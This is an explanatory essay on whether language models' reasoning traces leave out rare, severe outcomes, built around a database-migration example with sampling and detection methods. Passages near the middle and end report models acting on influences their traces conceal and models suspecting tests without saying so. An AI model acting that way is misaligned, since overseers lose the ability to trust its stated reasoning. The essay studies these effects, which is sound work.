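# Do language models overlook unlikely outcomes when they reason?

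## What it means for reasoning to leave an outcome out

The strongest language models now write out pages of reasoning before they answer a question. When asked whether a plan is safe, they usually name a few things that could go wrong, but not everything. The worry is that the missing outcomes are mostly the unlikely and disastrous ones, which would make the model's advice too optimistic in a way that readers of the reasoning couldn't explain. Testing this requires first deciding what counts as leaving an outcome out, because an outcome can be missing from the text for several reasons.

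### Sampling and the reasoning trace

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the program takes the question and everything written so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and draws one. That token joins the text and the calculation starts again. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, write the probability of a whole stretch of reasoning as the product of these draws:

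p(C₁ … C_K | Q) = p(C₁ | Q) × p(C₂ | Q, C₁) × … × p(C_K | Q, C₁ … C_K₋₁)

Here Q is the question and C₁ to C_K are the tokens in order. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long trace before it answers.

Much of that training scores a trace only by the answer it reaches. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with rules that checked the final answer and the format but did not directly assess the trace's content. Under such rules, listing possibilities thoroughly adds nothing to the model's reward unless it changes the final answer.

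*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) offers an explanation of why writing out steps helps language models. Its example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Encyclopedia pages about countries seldom describe the capital's climate, but pages about cities usually describe the city's. A model that first writes that the capital is Paris can then draw on what it learned from text about Paris. Each written step becomes input for every later step, so if the model never writes down a possible outcome, the later steps have no mention of it to build on.

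Language models sample each token, so the same question yields different traces on different runs. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that this makes a single trace an inadequate basis for interpreting a reasoning model. They use resampling, which means cutting a trace at a chosen sentence, letting the model continue from there many times, and comparing the continuations. Resampling can also start from the question alone.

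Operators can remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token, which produces the same trace every time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that this discards all other branches, however much probability they hold. If a danger comes up in 40% of sampled traces but not in the repeatable one, operators who rely on that trace will always miss it.

### Why a 1% outcome can decide the matter

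A tail outcome is an outcome of low probability, and the ones that matter most here also have severe consequences. Tail outcomes are events in the world, whereas the rare events in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* are unwanted pieces of text that a model seldom produces. The probability of an event can be very different from the probability that a model mentions it. Newspapers write about plane crashes much more often than about safe landings, so a model may readily mention a crash even though crashes are rare, and may hardly ever mention a dull technical fault that is more common.

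Take an everyday case. An engineer asks an assistant, built on a reasoning model, whether to run a database migration tonight. A migration changes how a live database stores its records. If it goes wrong, the usual remedy is to restore the last backup. The tail outcome is that the migration fails and the backup then proves corrupt, so that the records are gone for good. With invented round numbers, the risk of going ahead tonight looks like this:

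| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration succeeds | 89% | $0 | $0 |
| Migration fails, backup works | 10% | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Migration fails, backup is unrecoverable | 1% | $2,000,000 | $20,000 |

The last column adds up to an expected loss of $21,000, about 95% of which comes from the 1% row. The engineer could instead wait a day, test the backup, and replace it if it is bad. Suppose the delay costs $5,000. The migration still has an 11% chance of failing, but a failure would now always cost $10,000, which adds $1,100 to the expected loss. Waiting is therefore the better choice, with an expected loss of $6,100.

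If we delete the bottom row and treat every failure as recoverable, tonight's expected loss falls to $1,100. Going ahead then looks $5,000 better than waiting, which reverses the advice.

Expected loss is itself a simplification. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) object to defining risk as probability times consequence, because the product equates an unlikely catastrophe with a likely nuisance. A guaranteed $20,000 loss and a 1% chance of losing $2 million have the same expected loss, but a small firm might survive the first and not the second. Kaplan and Garrick prefer to keep the whole list of scenarios, each with its probability and its damage.

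### Omitted, discounted and silently considered outcomes

Suppose the assistant tells the engineer to go ahead tonight. In its trace, it weighs the low traffic after midnight, checks who is on call, and notes that the team can restore from backup if anything breaks. It never raises the possibility that the backup is bad. A bad backup is then an omitted outcome, meaning a possible outcome that the model never raises while reasoning.

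The trace's remark about restoring from backup is true only if the backup works, so the omission also distorts an item that is on the list. The economist Jing Li describes the same effect in people in *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability* (2008). In the paper's example, Bob is considering a bet on rain and has never thought of an earthquake. He may simply leave earthquakes out of account, or he may be unknowingly assuming that there will be no earthquake, which Li calls partial unawareness. If he learned that an earthquake was possible, he might revise his views about the rain bet too.

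In a different trace for the same question, the model might note that the backup could be corrupt but put the chance at one in ten thousand. This is a discounted outcome, which the model raises but gives too little weight. At that probability, tonight's expected loss is about $1,300, so the model again advises going ahead, this time because its estimate is too low. With these numbers, any probability below about 0.25% favours going ahead tonight, so an estimate can lead to the wrong advice without being wildly wrong.

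An outcome can also be silently considered, meaning that it affects the answer although the trace does not mention it. For example, the trace may cover only traffic and staffing, as in the omitted case, yet the assistant recommends waiting a day because of the risk to the data. The numbers inside a model carry a lot of information that never becomes text, and researchers have begun to read some of it. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a method for identifying concepts that a model is ready to put into words, such as a bug in code it is reading. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) applies a related tool to models that suspect they are being tested but don't mention it in their output. The paper adds that nobody can check such readings against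 the model's actual beliefs, which are unobservable. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) discusses at length the problem that a trace may not show what drove the answer.

### Telling the cases apart

A discounted outcome is the easiest to spot because the reasoning mentions it. A researcher can find the sentence about the backup and compare the weight the model gives that outcome with a defensible estimate of its likelihood. Without such an estimate, calling the outcome "discounted" is only an opinion, since a model may raise a remote possibility and rightly set it aside.

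When a reasoning trace doesn't mention an outcome, a researcher has to change the input and compare the answers to tell whether the outcome still influenced them. For example, a researcher could give the assistant two versions of a request that differ in one obscure detail, with a log showing last night's backup at its usual 400 gigabytes in the first and at 3 gigabytes in the second. The researcher would run each version a hundred times and keep the traces that never mention the backup. If the advice shifts towards waiting in the 3-gigabyte version, the state of the backup influenced the answer without appearing in the trace. If the advice stays the same, omission is the better explanation, though a hundred runs could miss a small influence. Macar and colleagues use the same principle when they add a hint to a multiple-choice question and look for traces where the hint changed the answer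 without being mentioned.

Asking a model whether the backup could be bad shows whether it knows that backups fail, but not whether it would have considered that possibility unprompted, because the question itself mentions it. Li encounters the same problem with human subjects, since asking someone to rank bets on an event makes that person aware of it. Schipper (2009), in *Revealed Unawareness*, gives a criterion based on choices instead. A person is unaware of an event exactly when neither the event nor its opposite makes any difference to what the person chooses. This distinguishes unawareness from certainty, because someone certain that the backup works would still gladly bet on its working.

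Wording and variation between runs both complicate any count of omissions. Kaplan and Garrick observe that a scenario such as "pipe break" is really a category, covering breaks of many kinds and sizes. Before they start counting, researchers need a rule for whether a trace that contains a broad phrase like "the migration could go badly wrong" has raised the unrecoverable backup. The same model may also mention an outcome in some runs and omit it in others. If the backup comes up in 30 traces out of 100, the model omitted it 70 times but can clearly raise it, so a rate over many runs is a better measure than a yes or no.

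### The catch-all, and what happens without one

Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase a complaint from critics of an early study of nuclear reactor safety. The critics argued that an analysis can list only finitely many of the infinite possible scenarios, and that the ones to worry about are those nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick's answer was to add an "other" category, which philosophers call a catch-all, for every scenario not already on the list.

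The probabilities of all the possibilities must add up to 1, so if an analyst divides the full 1 among the named scenarios, every unlisted outcome gets a probability of zero. Later evidence, such as a log entry showing a backup of 3 gigabytes, can't raise that probability. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times anything is zero.

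Leaving an outcome off a list in effect gives it a probability of zero, but the person who wrote the list may never have formed a view about it. As Li notes, someone unaware of an event is equally unaware of its negation, whereas nobody can coherently give both a probability of zero. The difference hardly matters for a decision that relies on the list, but it matters for a study of omission, because judging a possible outcome impossible is a mistake about the world, while not thinking of it is the result of an incomplete search. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) adds that a model in use will meet novel situations, where it must distinguish impossible events from unlikely ones.

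Kaplan and Garrick assign the catch-all a probability as they would any other line on the list. The evidence always includes the fact that nothing in the catch-all has happened yet, since any outcome that had happened would be listed by name. Suppose the engineer's team has run 200 migrations and has never met a result outside its list. If every underlying rate of unlisted results was equally plausible at the start, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 1/202, about 0.5%, that the next migration will produce one. A different starting assumption gives a different figure, and critics object to this. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) imagines someone with a wrapped book who wonders whether it is a novel or poetry and has never heard of short stories. Many philosophers say that there is no principled probability for this person to give to "something else" and that the catch-all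 must be dropped, but de Canson defends it.

Even a well-judged catch-all is of limited use in deciding what to do. Kaplan and Garrick point out that every option has its own unlisted scenarios, so their existence is not a reason to choose one option over another. Setting aside 0.5% for surprises would make the engineer more cautious about the whole estimate, but the engineer would have no particular reason to test the backup until somebody named the outcome.

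### Calibration and quantiles

We can only judge whether a stated probability is right if we know what it means. Kaplan and Garrick define a probability of 0.632 as the confidence you would have of drawing number 632 or lower from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, over many forecasts of "1%", the event should happen about one time in a hundred.

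Checking the probabilities stated for unlikely outcomes takes a lot of data. The chance that none of 100 independent events happens is 37% if each has a true probability of 1%, and 90% if each has a true probability of 0.1%. Seeing none happen in 100 cases is therefore only weak evidence that the risk is 0.1% rather than 1%. An omitted outcome is even harder to check because it has no stated probability.

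For amounts, such as the length of an outage, forecasters often give quantiles. A quantile is the value that the amount has a stated probability of falling below. If the 90% quantile for tonight's outage is two hours, the forecaster sees a 10% chance of a longer one. Leaving out an outcome that would cause a long outage can make the high quantiles too low. An assistant that never considers losing the backup might put even its 99.5% quantile at four hours, but if there is a 1% chance of an outage lasting weeks, that quantile should be weeks too.

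### The strong, weak and opposite claims

The title question can be read as asking about several different claims. The weak claim is that reasoning sometimes misses rare outcomes, as any finite search does. This is hard to deny, and it applies to people as well. Garrick, looking back on quantitative risk analysis, names incompleteness as the criticism that stands out most. If only the weak claim is true, a model's omissions should vary from run to run, and further runs should include many of the outcomes that earlier ones missed.

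The strong claim is that reasoning systematically excludes unlikely outcomes. A list of missed disasters isn't enough to support it, because a limited search will tend to miss uncommon outcomes anyway. Evidence for it would be a severe outcome that the model can describe on request but leaves out of nearly every trace, and more often than the length of the search can explain. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) distinguish tasks on which a model fails decisively from tasks on which it seems competent but is unstable. The strong claim predicts decisive failure on unlikely outcomes, while instability would fit the weak claim better.

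The opposite claim is that longer reasoning brings up more rare outcomes, because a long trace has room for afterthoughts and one danger can suggest another. This is compatible with the weak claim, since a longer search may find more outcomes and still miss some, but it conflicts with the strong claim, at least where extra length keeps turning up severe cases. More mentions do not guarantee better advice, however. If a model raises the corrupt backup on page eight of a ten-page trace and puts the chance at one in ten thousand, it has discounted the outcome instead of omitting it, and the engineer still runs the migration tonight.

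## Theory: why a reasoner that samples scenarios would miss rare ones

One simple way to picture reasoning is as sampling. The reasoner imagines one way things could turn out, then another, and stops after a while. It will miss some rare outcomes by chance, even if its beliefs about the world are perfectly accurate. The rate of these chance misses is a baseline for judging real models, which may miss more or fewer rare outcomes.

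### The chance of missing a scenario

Suppose a scenario comes up with probability p each time the reasoner imagines an outcome, and that the draws are independent. A single draw misses the scenario with probability 1 − p. The chances of independent events multiply, so the probability that n draws all miss it is

P(absent) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The unrecoverable backup in the migration example has a probability of 1%. A reasoner that draws twenty scenarios has a 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the reasoner needs 299 draws. For any outcome with a small probability p, the number of draws needed for that 95% chance is about 3/p.

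| Probability of the scenario | Absent from 20 draws | Absent from 100 draws | Absent from 300 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 29 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 74% | 2,995 |

Suppose the engineer's assistant averages the losses over 20 imagined migrations. In 82% of cases, none of them includes a lost backup, and the assistant wrongly advises going ahead tonight. In the other 18%, at least one does, which adds $100,000 or more to the estimate, although the true expected loss is $21,000. The errors cancel out over many decisions, but in any one decision the assistant will probably be too optimistic. A range of losses based on the same imagined migrations will usually be too narrow as well, which is one explanation offered for overconfident forecast intervals.

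A list can look thorough and still have large gaps. If a plan can fail in 30 mutually exclusive ways, each with a 1% chance, 20 draws will miss about 25 of them on average, with a combined probability of about 25%.

The formula has no term for severity, so a reasoner of this kind misses a 1% catastrophe as often as a 1% nuisance. Missing the catastrophe stands out only because it has worse consequences. The arithmetic therefore supports the weak claim, that any finite search misses rare outcomes. The strong claim holds only if the reasoner also samples severe outcomes less often than their real probability implies, or considers fewer scenarios than it appears to.

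### Why a long trace can be a small sample

A model builds each step of a reasoning trace on what it has already written, so the steps are not independent draws. If the model starts by treating the migration as a scheduling question, its later steps will tend to be about scheduling.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose one trace in ten opens with the safety of the data, and each of its considerations then has a 10% chance of being the bad backup. The other nine open with scheduling and never get to the backup. Averaged over all traces, the chance per consideration is still 1%. But the probability that a trace with 20 considerations misses the backup is now

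0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 91%

Nine independent draws would miss the backup about as often as a trace of 20 considerations does, so the trace's effective sample size is 9. Extending the trace hardly helps, because the nine in ten traces that are about scheduling never mention the backup, however long they run. Even a trace of 400 considerations misses it 90% of the time, about as often as ten independent draws would. With 20 separate runs of 20 considerations, each with a fresh opening, the chance that every run misses it would be only 16%.

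Whatever numbers are used, variation in p between traces raises the overall chance of a miss for a given average p, because (1 − p)ⁿ is a convex function of p.

Dependence between steps can also help a model find rare outcomes. A model that avoids repeating itself won't list the successful migration 18 times. Once it has written "it works" and "it fails and we restore the backup", the lost backup is the only row left in the engineer's table. This is the best theoretical case for expecting longer reasoning to bring up more rare outcomes. Experiments that count the possibilities a model lists give direct evidence about which effect is larger.

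### Sampling in proportion to stakes

A reasoner that imagines outcomes at their true frequency needs many samples to find a rare disaster. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) give two examples in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*. Someone deciding this way whether to play Russian roulette would need 51 samples to decline at least 99.99% of the time. For a risk such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, they assume a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, so the rider would need almost 700,000 samples to have an even chance of imagining the disaster at least once.

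The remedy comes from a statistical method called importance sampling. The reasoner deliberately draws some outcomes more often than they happen, then gives each draw a weight that corrects for this. In its simplest form, the reasoner draws each outcome o with a probability q(o) that is proportional to its real probability times the size of its stakes:

q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o)|

Here u(o) is the gain or loss from outcome o. In the migration example, the expected loss is $21,000, of which $20,000 comes from the lost backup and $1,000 from a recoverable failure, so a single draw is the lost backup 95% of the time.

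To correct for the distortion, the reasoner multiplies each drawn loss by p(o)/q(o). For the lost backup, the ratio is 1% divided by 95.2%, and multiplying it by the $2,000,000 loss gives $21,000. For the recoverable failure, the ratio is 10% divided by 4.8%, and multiplying it by the $10,000 loss also gives $21,000, so either draw alone gives the right expected loss.

But calculating q exactly requires the total of $21,000, which is what the reasoner is trying to find. Lieder and colleagues avoid this by dividing the weighted sum by the sum of the weights. With few draws, this estimate exaggerates extreme outcomes. In Russian roulette, a single sampled outcome is almost always death. The estimated loss is then about six times the true expected loss, but the decision is still right. They argue that this bias is worth accepting when there is little time to think.

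Their account therefore predicts that people overestimate the frequency of extreme events rather than neglect them, because they remember such events more strongly and recall them more easily. To test this, the researchers asked 100 people how many American adults had experienced each of a list of events in 2015, and excluded 22 who failed attention checks. The more extreme people judged an event to be, the more they tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events. They overestimated the frequency of murder by a factor of 159 and underestimated that of moving home by about half.

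People can also underweight rare outcomes, even extreme ones. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports an experiment in which participants learned the odds from experience. They underweighted rare outcomes and overweighted extreme ones, but rarity had a considerably larger effect. When an outcome was both rare and extreme, participants still underweighted it, though less than if it had only been rare. The missed-sample problem may explain this, since a small sample of past experience may not contain the rare event.

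It isn't clear that language models have any counterpart to stakes-weighted memory. Training on next-word prediction rewards a model for matching the text, whatever the stakes for a future user. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the internet over-represents unlikely events, so the text does have some weighting built in. But newsworthiness is a poor guide to what would hurt a particular engineer, and the text doesn't supply the correcting weights. An operator can imitate both steps by asking first for the most damaging outcomes and then, separately, for the probability of each. This still finds only outcomes that the model can produce, because the method multiplies stakes by probability, and a scenario with no chance of coming up stays at zero.

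### What language models sample

The probability that a language model samples a scenario (p in the formula) can differ from the probability that the scenario happens, for several reasons.

The most mechanical reason is that the software that picks each token can exclude unlikely ones. Under a common setting called top-k, it draws only from the k most probable tokens. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) suggests that only top-p with the share set to 1, which discards nothing, leaves the model's own distribution undistorted. Under a stricter setting, a discarded token has a probability of exactly zero, so no number of runs will produce it at that point in the text. But these settings exclude tokens, not scenarios, and a model can often reach the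 same scenario through other wording.

Training can have a similar effect. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a set of options with stated probabilities and asked it to pick one with those probabilities. With five options at 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, the model chose the first in essentially all of 200 separate calls. A sampler that followed those probabilities would miss the 5% option in only about one of every 28,000 sets of 200 calls. The calls are independent, so the missed-sample formula still applies, but the model's p for the 5% option is close to zero, so more calls would barely help.

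The same model could describe the distributions accurately. Jang and colleagues measured the error as the share of probability that would have to move to match the target, averaged over five tasks. The error was 0.52 when the model drew one answer per call and 0.03 when it stated all the probabilities in one call. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before each draw reduced the error only to 0.43. Raising the temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities, didn't solve the problem either. On some targets the model put so much probability on its first choice that recovering a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and the interface allows at most 2.

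Jang and colleagues attribute much of the collapse to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the open OLMo-2 models, the error rose from 0.24 before this training to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after its three stages. The last stage rewards answers that a program can check, much like the training of reasoning models. In the experiment, the model omitted an option that it could describe on request, which is part of what the strong claim predicts. But the task was to choose at random from a given list, not to think of dangers, and the choice had no consequences. Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe a related collapse towards typical answers in jokes and stories, and restore variety by asking the model for several responses with their probabilities.

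The scenarios a model samples may also lean towards good outcomes. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) propose in *Exploring Value Biases* that a model's spontaneous answers mix what is typical with what is ideal. They asked GPT-4 for the average number of hours of television a person watches in a day, the ideal number, and the first number that came to mind. At temperature zero, it answered 3.5, 2 and 2.5, so its spontaneous answer was shifted from the average towards the ideal. Spontaneous answers shifted the same way in 24 of 36 categories.

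That count is weaker evidence than it seems. Many of the spontaneous answers were close to 3 regardless of the question, including 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day. When the ideal is zero and the average is large, any small number counts as a shift towards the ideal. A second experiment partly avoids this problem. Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave the model 100 people's weekly hours, with an average of about 45. Some prompts described more glubbing as healthy and others as harmful. The model reported the average accurately, but its spontaneous numbers shifted in the direction the prompt presented as better. A later version, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), reports the same pattern in areas such as public health and economic trends.

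If the same pull towards the ideal affects imagined scenarios, it would make disasters in particular less likely to be sampled. Lieder's mechanism favours both very good and very bad outcomes, whereas this pull favours only the very good ones. If it halved the chance of drawing the lost backup, from 1% to 0.5%, 20 draws would miss it 90% of the time. These experiments can't show such an effect, though, because they collected quick single numbers instead of reasoning about risks. The pull might even help when a user asks what could go wrong, because a good answer to that question includes serious dangers.

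### When the link between two facts fails

So far the danger has had a fixed probability, but evidence often changes it. The risk of a lost backup might be 1% in general but 60% once the log shows a backup of 3 gigabytes instead of 400. To raise its estimate, the assistant must infer from the file size that the backup is incomplete, and then that restoring from it could fail.

This is the kind of connection that Prystawski and colleagues illustrate with the climate of France's capital. If A affects C only through B, a reasoner can work out the missing link by adding up over the possible values of B:

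P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A)

Researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial data. Each dataset came from a network of 100 linked variables, and each training example showed only some of them. Some pairs of strongly related variables never appeared in the same example. When the examples grouped variables that influenced each other, the models estimated the relationships between these held-out pairs more accurately if they first generated values for other relevant variables. Generating values for irrelevant variables did not improve accuracy.

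When the examples grouped variables that had little to do with each other, the estimates moved towards how common the target value was overall. Prystawski and colleagues say their theory doesn't explain why the models fall back to that particular figure. The models were tiny by current standards, and their task was to estimate probabilities for variables the researchers had named.

In the migration example, an assistant that fell back to the unconditional rate would put the chance of a lost backup at 1% despite the alarming log. If it raised the danger at that figure, the lost backup would be a discounted outcome. If it were sampling scenarios instead, it would probably omit the lost backup. Twenty independent draws would almost never miss the lost backup at 60%, but they would miss it 82% of the time at 1%. A danger that is rare in general but likely in the case at hand may therefore be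 especially easy to overlook, and an extra reasoning step may be especially valuable there.

### Whether the tail is in the distribution at all

If a model gives an outcome zero probability, it will never produce that outcome, however many scenarios it samples. In early work on small models, *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) used one model to generate an artificial language in which every sentence's true probability could be calculated, then trained other models on it. The trained models underestimated the probability of new sentences, and the rarer the sentence, the larger the error. More training data reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13%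 when it was an improbable one. Models have improved greatly since then, and both studies tested rare text rather than rare events.

Two studies from 2025 come closer to testing how models treat events, and their results seem to conflict. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 openings with endings of different kinds. For "chilling a drink using", the probable ending is "ice", the improbable one "snow", the impossible one "fire" and the inconceivable one "yesterday". They measured how unlikely each ending was according to five models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families. On average, all five separated the categories in the expected order. In one model that they followed through training, the distinction between improbable and impossible emerged last.

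*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* reaches a much less favourable result with 35 models. It pairs unlikely sentences, such as "the cure for the disease was discovered by the guest", with impossible ones, such as "the cure for the disease was discovered by the medication". On the hardest pairs, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half of the time, and larger models did no better.

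Much of the difference comes from the test sentences. In the hardest pairs, the impossible sentence deliberately uses the word more closely associated with the event, since "medication" is related to curing a disease and "guest" is not. Hu and colleagues didn't build this conflict into their items. Their impossible endings mostly break physical laws, whereas the impossible sentences about cures give a lifeless thing a role that only a living one can fill. Lepori and colleagues class the second kind of violation as inconceivable, so the two studies use "impossible" for different things.

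Lepori and colleagues also took pairs of sentences from different categories, subtracted a model's internal activations for one sentence from those for the other, and averaged the differences to get a direction for each pair of categories. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions reliably separated the sentences, even in pairs that sentence probabilities had ranked wrongly because of word association.

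In one set of examples, the researchers predicted how many people would call an event possible, using either internal directions in Google's Gemma-2-9B or the probability the model gave the sentence. For staying awake for 5 hours, 5 days and 5 years, the people's answers were 100%, 53% and 5%. Predictions from the internal directions were 94%, 67% and 25%, while those from sentence probability stayed near 60% for all three. A model can therefore represent how possible an event is even when the probability it gives the sentence doesn't reflect this.

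These findings make it less likely that models omit rare outcomes because they have no representation of them. They also suggest that, if word association guides what a model writes, a model asked about databases is more likely to mention a corrupt backup than an equally likely danger from an unrelated field. However, the "improbable" events in these studies are mostly odd rather than rare. People gave those used by Hu and colleagues an average likelihood rating of 46 out of 100. All three studies also supplied the sentences to be judged, so they tested whether models recognise a possibility, not whether they would think of it.

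## Reading and resampling reasoning traces to detect omissions

To test whether a model would think of a danger unprompted, researchers have to ask a question that doesn't name the danger. They can then check whether one reasoning trace mentions it, or run the model many times and count the traces that do. They can also add a mention of the danger to a trace and see whether the answer changes, or look for signs of the danger in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before writing each token. None of these methods proves an omission by itself, mostly because a model can take something into account without writing it down.

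### Searching a single trace

The simplest check is to decide what counts as raising the outcome and then read the trace step by step. In the engineer's migration, a keyword search for "backup" would miss "the dump might be truncated", which should count, and would flag "we can restore from backup", which shouldn't. Researchers therefore often use another language model as a checker, or software that compares sentences by meaning. Macar and colleagues use such software to tell whether an idea they removed from a trace comes back later in other words.

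Finding the lost backup rules out an omission in that run. If the search finds nothing, the next run might still mention it.

The checker's mistakes matter more when mentions are rare. Suppose the lost backup comes up in 5 of 1,000 traces, and the checker finds all five but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will report about 25 mentions, 20 of them false. The researcher can remove the false ones by reading the 25 flagged traces. Any mentions the checker missed would be much harder to recover, because they could be in any of the other 975.

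### Counting mentions over many traces

A researcher can run the model 100 times on the same question and compare the mention rate with the missed-sample baseline. For a 1% outcome and 20 independent considerations per trace, the baseline is a mention in about 18% of traces. A mention rate of 30% for the lost backup would be better than the baseline. A rate of 2% would suggest that something besides the length of the search keeps the danger out of the traces, which is part of the evidence required for the strong claim.

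A mention rate measured by resampling is an estimate. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly the noise in resampling shrinks. It took 1,000 continuations from each point in a model's reasoning on two questions, divided them into separate groups, and compared the spread of final answers between groups. The differences shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of continuations, as they would for independent draws, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. If 30 of 100 traces mention a danger, the true mention rate is probably between 21% and 39%. If none of the 100 mention it, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

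Resampling can also locate the point in a trace after which the model is unlikely to mention a danger. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced a method that takes one complete response and resamples alternatives at each token. The method looks for "forking tokens", single tokens that greatly change the text that follows. Bigelow and colleagues found that, with enough samples, the distribution of final answers barely changes over long stretches of text but changes sharply at a few forks.

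Both papers track the model's final answer, but a researcher could track mentions of the lost backup in the same way. In the invented example where one trace in ten opens with the safety of the data, about 9% of traces sampled from the question alone would mention the backup. That share would rise to 88% after an opening about data safety and fall to zero after one about scheduling, which would place the omission at the opening of the trace.

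The procedure can itself miss unlikely text, because Bigelow and colleagues resampled only alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5% at a given position. If the model opens with data safety in 3% of runs because of one unlikely first token, the analysis never follows that opening, although later text might still mention the same danger.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Their main dataset covered 100 multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters each, and it took 1.77 billion tokens. They reduced the number of samples needed by pooling results from neighbouring positions, which made 30 continuations about as informative as 100. At the largest forks, however, pooling was slightly worse than the raw counts. Estimating only an overall mention rate takes far fewer tokens, because every run can start from the question. Three thousand traces of 2,000 tokens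 each come to 6 million tokens.

### Estimating what the model has yet to mention

A mention rate requires the researcher to name the danger first. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives some information about scenarios that nobody has named yet. Suppose the researcher asks how the migration is most likely to cause serious harm, collects 50 traces, and records the main scenario in each. Most of the scenarios turn up several times, but six traces each name a scenario that appears in no other trace. The estimated share of the model's distribution that is still unseen is

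unseen share ≈ (scenarios seen exactly once) / (number of traces) = 6/50 = 12%

If you read 49 of the 50 traces and then the one you left out, its scenario will be new to you only if it is one of the six that appear just once. This happens for six of the 50 traces you could leave out, so the chance that a further trace brings a new scenario is about 6 in 50.

The same result follows from the missed-sample formula. A scenario with probability p appears exactly once in n traces with probability n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the scenario's share of the distribution times the chance that n − 1 traces all miss it. Summing over all scenarios gives the expected unseen share after n − 1 traces, which is almost the same as after n.

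The unseen 12% is unlikely to be a single scenario, because 50 traces would miss a scenario with a 12% chance only about once in 600 tries. It could easily be a dozen scenarios at 1% each. The estimate is also rough because it is based on only six unrepeated scenarios. Chance could have produced three or nine instead, which would give estimates of 6% or 18%.

This 12% describes what the model might still write, not the chance that something unforeseen will happen to the database. Suppose the 50 traces name only a failed migration, a slow migration and a login problem, each many times. No scenario appears exactly once, so the estimate of the unseen share is zero. Yet all 50 traces omit the lost backup, which makes up 95% of the engineer's expected loss. If the model has almost no chance of writing that scenario, further runs will make the list look complete even though the lost backup is still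 missing. Conversely, the unseen 12% might consist entirely of far-fetched scenarios that would never occur.

The estimate also depends on how the researcher groups scenarios. Counting "backup truncated" and "backup encrypted with a lost key" separately produces more scenarios that appear only once than grouping both under "backup unusable". The estimate applies only to the sampling settings used, such as the top-p of 0.95 that Macar and colleagues chose.

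### Why silence is weak evidence

Researchers call a trace unfaithful if it leaves out something that influenced the answer. Macar and colleagues cited earlier demonstrations of this, including work at Anthropic, and used resampling to study how such an influence works. They gave a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

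Next, they copied longer and longer pieces of each trace into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish each piece 100 times. The more of the trace it received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The word "Wait", which often comes before a model rechecks its work, also appeared 30% less often in traces produced with a hint.

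An unmentioned influence can therefore change the text in ways that a keyword search would miss. The same paper tested Qwen3-8B on résumés that differed only in the candidate's name, which suggested a gender and an ethnicity. Gender and ethnicity almost never appear in the traces from such tests. But when the researchers compared hundreds of traces per résumé, they found that the name affected which other points came up, and that these differences accounted for 77.5% of its effect on the decision, averaged over eight résumés. The result was statistically significant for five of them. A researcher could compare traces from the engineer's 400-gigabyte and 3-gigabyte logs in the same way, looking for shifts in tone or emphasis even if the model never writes that the backup is bad.

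These experiments show that a hint can influence a model's answer without being mentioned in the reasoning trace. They can't show how common this is, because the researchers chose questions on which the hint worked and traces that didn't mention it.

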